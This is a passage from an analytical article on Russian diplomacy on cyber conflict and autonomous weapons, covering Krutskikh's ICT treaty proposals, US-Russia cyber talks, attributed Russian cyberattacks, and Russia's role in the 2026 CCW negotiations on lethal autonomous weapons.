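Many Western readers took the speech as a threat. By the time Ignatius's column appeared, American intelligence agencies had accused Russia of hacking the Democratic Party and leaking its emails, and "I'm warning you" sounded like advance notice. Ignatius suggested that the speech might have been a precursor of the doctrine of December 2016. The doctrine is weak evidence of a threat, because it mostly describes dangers to Russia. Ajir and Vailliant's *Russian Information Warfare* (2018) found that the vast majority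 of Russian writing on information conflict was defensive in tone. A better reason to take the warning seriously came a year after the speech, when the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that the army had information operations troops. Meduza's *Moscow's cyber defense* (2017) concluded from new laws and officials' remarks that Russia was preparing for both attack and defence.

Krutskikh may instead have been pleading for equal treatment, as he did throughout his career. He may also have been boasting to his audience of Russian specialists, who had an interest in hearing that their field was as important as nuclear physics. He was a diplomat with no known authority over hackers, and he may have said only a vague "something" because he knew of no particular weapon.

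Krutskikh was most likely making both a threat and a plea, because he wanted the Americans to negotiate as equals and expected them to do so only once Russia could hurt them. *Weaponizing Cyberspace* compares this with a remark attributed to Stalin, that a bomber able to reach America would make it "easier to talk to Truman". Arming while negotiating does not prove bad faith. The Wilson Center's *A Cyber Treaty With Russia* notes that Ronald Reagan signed a missile treaty with Moscow while investing heavily in missile defence.

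His history is less convincing. The Soviet test in 1949 did not quickly lead to talks between equals. Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, and the two countries did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963. In 1948, the Soviet Union was calling for a ban on nuclear weapons while secretly building one. Western officials suspected Russia of doing much the same with ICTs, so the comparison supported their case more than his.

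### Talks with Washington

*Security First, Technology Second* (Soldatov, 2016) describes private meetings on the subject between Russian and American officials and generals, held every April since 2007 in the Bavarian resort of Garmisch. The participants were friendly, but their views of the internet were "diametrically different".

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Putin agreed on three links to keep a computer incident from turning into a crisis. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, their nuclear risk reduction centres would pass on urgent questions, and a hotline would connect the White House with Russia's Security Council. They also set up a working group, which the Americans suspended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The link through the nuclear centres survived, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering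 in the presidential election, though this could not settle who was responsible for the hacking.

Russian officials say the Americans cancelled a meeting in Geneva at the last minute in early 2018. Putin made his four proposals on 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before the US presidential election. Three of them (regular talks, emergency channels and an agreement on preventing incidents) would have helped both sides in a crisis. The fourth, a mutual guarantee against interference, was harder to accept because it would have treated a country accused of election interference as the equal of its accuser. In October the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers with a series of cyberattacks, and a senior official, John Demers, dismissed Putin's offer as cheap propaganda.

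Talks restarted after Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. Experts from both sides then met to discuss ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In January 2022 the FSB arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies, and said it had acted at Washington's request. The arrests showed that the talks could produce results, but they also supported the critics' complaint that Russia was able to act against its criminal hackers and usually chose not to.

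Russia and the United States jointly sponsored resolution 76/19, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2021. It welcomed the reports of both the OEWG and the expert group, ending three years of rival resolutions. It mentioned further binding obligations only as a future possibility. Krutskikh said that same month that a war in cyberspace was already under way, so his alarming public language evidently did not prevent a compromise at the UN.

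The understanding lasted less than three months. The talks stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian officials complained that Washington had closed the channel, and a month into the invasion Krutskikh told Newsweek that Russia remained open to dialogue "regardless of geopolitics". The Americans did break off the contacts, but it is hard to see how any administration could have continued them as before.

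### Attributed attacks and Russian denials

Seger lists Russian operations from the attacks on Estonia in 2007 to interference in Moldova's elections in 2025, and calls Russia the biggest source of cybercrime. His list includes both state operations and attacks by criminal gangs, and the evidence of government control varies a good deal. The United States blamed a gang, not the Russian government, for the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021.

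The case against Russian military intelligence, the GRU, is much stronger. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine, the same week that the General Assembly called on states to follow the new voluntary norms. In October 2020 the United States charged GRU officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide. No court has tried the officers, but several governments reached similar conclusions, and the indictment described the operations in detail.

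In 2015, Russia could not defend itself by arguing that the norm on infrastructure covers only peacetime, because it insisted it was not a party to the fighting in Ukraine. In February 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion, another attack disabled satellite modems across Ukraine and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia. A month after the attack, Krutskikh called in Newsweek for states to leave critical infrastructure alone.

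Russia denies responsibility for all such attacks. In June 2017 Putin suggested that "patriotic" private hackers might have acted on their own. *Don't Believe What Putin Is Saying About 'Patriotic' Russian Hackers* (Maurer and Farrell, 2017) urged readers to reject that explanation. Even if it were true, Russia would still be expected under the 2015 norms not to knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts. Weber told OCCRP that Russia had a tacit agreement with cybercriminals who left Russian targets alone. He added that strong sovereignty clauses in a treaty would help Moscow claim that it could not investigate or had found nothing.

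Russian counter-charges have some substance too. Journalists and researchers have traced Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, to the United States and Israel. In June 2022 General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, confirmed that his forces had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine. Krutskikh was right that Western armies use ICTs as weapons. But Western governments do not generally deny having offensive cyber forces, and they argue for limits on their use. Krutskikh demanded that states renounce such weapons altogether, while his government denied using them.

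Russia has also used the lack of a treaty as a defence. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that in March 2023 Russia and Iran told the OEWG that states would be accountable for acts such as peacetime attacks on critical infrastructure only after the UN adopted a binding treaty. This position contradicts the consensus reports in which Russia had agreed that international law already applies to ICTs, and it would excuse every attack that Western governments have attributed to Russia.

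## Artificial intelligence in warfare and autonomous weapons

Krutskikh often spoke about ICTs as weapons but seems to have said little or nothing in public about AI in warfare. He did not discuss AI in his long 2022 interview, and no statement by him on lethal autonomous weapons at a UN forum is known. He edited the three-volume textbook on information security but was not its sole author, so a passage on AI in it would be weak evidence of his own views.

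Krutskikh wanted states to promise never to turn ICTs into weapons. One could read this promise as covering drones that find their own targets, since they depend on software and chips, but he is not known to have drawn that conclusion. The officials who do speak for Russia on AI weapons oppose new restrictions on them.

### Who speaks for Russia

The Foreign Ministry divides responsibility for AI between two departments. Krutskikh's old department deals with AI as a means of deception and crime, which is why its officials have complained about deepfakes and fraudsters. The Department for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control handles AI in weapons. Vorontsov, a deputy director there, explained the policy in October 2025, in the same First Committee speech in which he offered to discuss binding ICT agreements. Zhdanova (2025), acting head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, had presented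 much the same policy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that February in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*. The Russian Federation set out the policy most fully in a document it sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025.

All three texts favour discussing lethal autonomous weapons in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states set up the expert group, which first met in 2017, and approved non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

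### Definition, human control and existing law

Russia's 2025 submission lists conditions that a definition of autonomous weapons should meet, but does not provide a definition. A definition should describe types of weapons, allow for future development, be understandable to engineers and soldiers as well as lawyers, and not affect civilian robotics. It should also not describe the weapons "through functions only". This last condition matters most, because the usual definitions cover any weapon that performs certain functions on its own, whatever its type. They could therefore include air defence batteries that have fired on incoming missiles automatically for decades. Russia says states should not put existing highly automated systems into a special category that needs urgent bans.

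In an earlier working paper for the CCW expert group, Russia had described lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out missions without any operator involvement. Under that description, a drone that chose its own target after an operator launched it would probably fall outside the category, and so might a drone that counts as a munition because it explodes on impact. Zhdanova told the OSCE that no working models of lethal autonomous weapons existed. That may be true under a narrow enough definition, but a treaty using such a definition would not restrict any weapons that armies now have.

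Russia accepts that humans must control AI weapons and calls this an important constraint. An operator or an "upper-level control system" must be able to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off. Including a control system as an alternative to an operator apparently allows one machine to supervise another. The official who assigns the weapon's mission and orders its use is responsible for that use and must understand how the weapon works.

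States would decide for themselves how to exercise this control. The submission suggests limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and mentions testing, training and better reliability. For example, a commander might send ten attack drones to search a valley for two hours and strike anything their software recognises as a tank. No one would check each target before it was struck, but Russia could still say that a human was in control because the commander had chosen the valley, the time and the kind of target.

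The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a treaty, also recommends limits on targets, duration and area. The dispute is largely about whether such limits should be compulsory and whether they are enough. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which many treaty supporters use, and says terms such as predictability and reliability have no general relation to law and only politicise the talks. Its objection to reliability is odd, since it lists "increased reliability and fault tolerance" first among its own methods of control.

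Russia says existing international law, including humanitarian law, applies fully to AI weapons and needs no adaptation. Vorontsov cited the rules against indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, the duty to take precautions for civilians, and Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether a new weapon is lawful. These are real limits, but each government conducts its own Article 36 reviews and need not publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was serious.

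Russia also argues that the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" cannot by themselves justify a ban. The wording comes from a clause that the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899 to protect people in cases the treaties did not cover. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the clause alone can prohibit a weapon, so Russia's reading is not unusual.

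Russia also expects these weapons to hit military targets more accurately than human operators and so endanger fewer civilians. The submission lists the operator's mental and physical state and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the human weaknesses they could remove. A machine does not get tired or frightened, and a soldier's prejudice can lead to crimes. But his conscience can also prevent them, for example when he refuses to fire on people who are surrendering.

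### Why Russia prefers the CCW expert group

Vorontsov said the group could balance humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests, and he praised its consensus rule. Russia would also accept a discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body that is open to all UN members and also works by consensus. It objects to the summits on the responsible military use of AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Vorontsov said these summits took place without the overwhelming majority of UN members and were meant to present the absent countries with arrangements made behind closed doors. Russia was absent, but he exaggerated how many others were, since more than 90 governments sent representatives to the 2024 summit in Seoul.

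Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, so poor attendance cannot be Russia's reason for opposing it as a forum. In December 2023 the Assembly passed resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on lethal autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia voted against it, as did Belarus, India and Mali. A year later Russia voted against resolution 79/62, which called for consultations in New York and passed by 166 votes to 3. Only Russia and North Korea voted against resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, but Russia then sent in a submission at that resolution's invitation. In November 2025 the First Committee approved another text on lethal autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, and the United States also voted against it.

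### The talks of September and November 2026

The expert group had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement. Tan's (2026) dispatch for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised a Washington Post report on the last day of the group's September session. According to the report, American and Russian diplomats had the text heavily rewritten in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers present. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

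The deleted passages would have required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, and users to consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI was also deleted. Russia's role is less surprising than America's, since Russia had objected in writing to the words "predictability" and "reliability" a year earlier. Tan notes that several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the Trump administration was rewriting.

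The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held every five years, to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to oppose binding negotiations. On the first day, Russia held up the proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By Friday the talks were running past their deadline, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) counted Russia among the countries "dragging their feet".

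*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the conference ended. Løvold favours a treaty and had to rely partly on reports from closed meetings. A clear majority of states first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Over the following days, the majority made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying Russia and the United States. They replaced "protocol" with "instrument", which could contain both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

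The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling whether it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks will continue until 2028. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions permitting any negotiations. That may have been true, but Russia had known for three years that this decision was due in 2026, and a government can also withhold instructions when it wants to refuse without arguing.

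### The charge of obstruction and Russian military practice

Critics say Russia praises the CCW expert group because it can block a treaty there. Løvold concludes that the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over any move towards binding rules, and that governments serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, said that armies were already using AI to choose targets and that delay put civilians at risk.

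Russia generally argues that a treaty without the main military powers would be of little use, and that consensus keeps those powers in the talks. Vorontsov complained that rival forums undermined the practical work already going on in Geneva. Russia's argument has some merit, because a treaty that only Austria and Mexico observed would not protect anybody in Ukraine. But treaties without the great powers can still change behaviour, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did for some years in countries that never joined it. In November, Russia also went well beyond insisting on consensus when it rejected even the word "negotiate", although the proposed text would still have allowed it to veto the result.

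Some Russian experts doubt that a ban is possible. Vadim Kozyulin argued at a Moscow seminar that states could neither ban lethal autonomous systems nor halt their development, according to the PIR Center (2026), a Russian arms control institute. Kozyulin works at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy but was speaking as a scholar, and Russian diplomats do not go that far in public.

The Russian armed forces clearly want AI. Shortly before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022) described a defence sector strongly attracted to the technology. Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023) contrasted the sector's hopes with its means. Early claims about actual use were often poorly supported. In 2022, press reports suggested that the KUB-BLA, a small Russian drone that explodes on its target, might be using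 AI to choose targets in Ukraine, based on its maker's advertising. *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, published by the American think tank CSIS, judged that it probably was not.

That judgement is now out of date. On 23 February 2025 First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said on television that Russia was already building neural networks into military equipment for data processing and "the prompt destruction of the target", according to TASS's *AI already being integrated into Russian equipment* (2025). Three days later Zhdanova told the OSCE that there were no working models of lethal autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if a person still approves each strike, but Manturov did not say that. In June 2025 the military intelligence service of Ukraine, a party to the war, said that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and select targets on its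 own. In December Defence Minister Andrey Belousov asked for "particular attention" to AI in the armed forces, referring to its benefits for military operations and commanders' decisions, not to its risks, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025).

Zhdanova dismissed accusations that Russia used new weapons irresponsibly as unfounded or fabricated. She responded that Ukrainian drones had killed 98 civilians in the first half of 2024 and that their operators could see the victims clearly on their screens. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians in the Kherson region. Although both sets of accusations reveal little about autonomy because people steered the drones, they show that human control does not guarantee lawful conduct. This is one reason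 many treaty supporters want limits on targets and locations as well as human control.

### Opposite answers on ICTs and AI weapons

Russia's position on AI weapons is currently nearly the opposite of the one Krutskikh defended on ICTs, and consensus is almost the only point the two share. Its opposition to AI rules is not absolute, however. Vorontsov saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions "to date", and Zhdanova did not rule out a future treaty built on concepts other than "responsible behaviour".

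| Question | ICTs | AI weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Is existing law enough? | No, it may not always fit and leaves gaps | Yes, and it needs no adaptation |
| Are voluntary norms useful? | Yes, but they are insufficient | They are premature |
| What if terms have no agreed definition? | Russia wrote its own into a draft treaty in 2011 | States should agree on terms before considering new rules |
| Should the General Assembly start the work? | Yes, and Russia sponsored the resolutions | No, the CCW expert group is the best forum |
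| How should the talks reach decisions? | By consensus | By consensus |

The division of work within the ministry does not explain the contrast, since Vorontsov took both positions in one speech. The lack of definitions does not explain it either, since that did not stop Russia from proposing an ICT treaty. Russia voted against the 2023 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, although it began with a request for governments' views, as Russia's own 1998 resolution on information security had.

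Voting rules explain Russia's tactics better than they explain its aims. Russia prefers negotiating bodies to work by consensus, but it has been willing to create them by majority vote in the General Assembly, as it did for the first OEWG and the cybercrime treaty. It would lose such a vote on lethal autonomous weapons overwhelmingly, so it has good reason to keep the subject in Geneva.

There is a respectable legal argument for treating ICTs and autonomous weapons differently. Most hostile acts through ICTs happen in peacetime and fall short of an armed attack, so humanitarian law does not apply to them and states disagree about what other rules require. Armies mostly use autonomous weapons in war, where humanitarian law applies from the start. The argument would be more persuasive if Russia wanted new ICT rules only for peacetime, but Krutskikh's proposed ban covered wartime too. He worried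 that applying the law of war to ICTs would legitimise them as weapons, and Russian officials do not seem to have the same worry about AI. Humanitarian law may also have a gap when it comes to autonomous weapons, because a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which is hard if he does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when.

Military interest is probably the main reason Russia treats an ICT treaty differently from limits on AI weapons. An ICT treaty would constrain Russia less than its hacking ability would suggest, because it could go on denying attacks as it does now, and the rules on foreign content would support its controls at home. Krutskikh also regarded the United States as the dominant power in ICTs, and a weaker competitor gains more from limits on both sides. Limits on autonomy, however, would affect equipment that Russia is developing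 for a war in which drones cause a large share of the casualties. Violations could also be harder to deny than cyberattacks, since Ukrainian engineers can examine a captured drone's processor and software, although this may not prove who or what chose a particular target.

Austria also takes different positions in the two fields. It led the resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons and wants binding rules for them, but on ICTs it sides with the European Union, which prefers to apply existing law. A government can therefore want a treaty in one field and not the other without acting in bad faith. The United States now resists new treaties in both.
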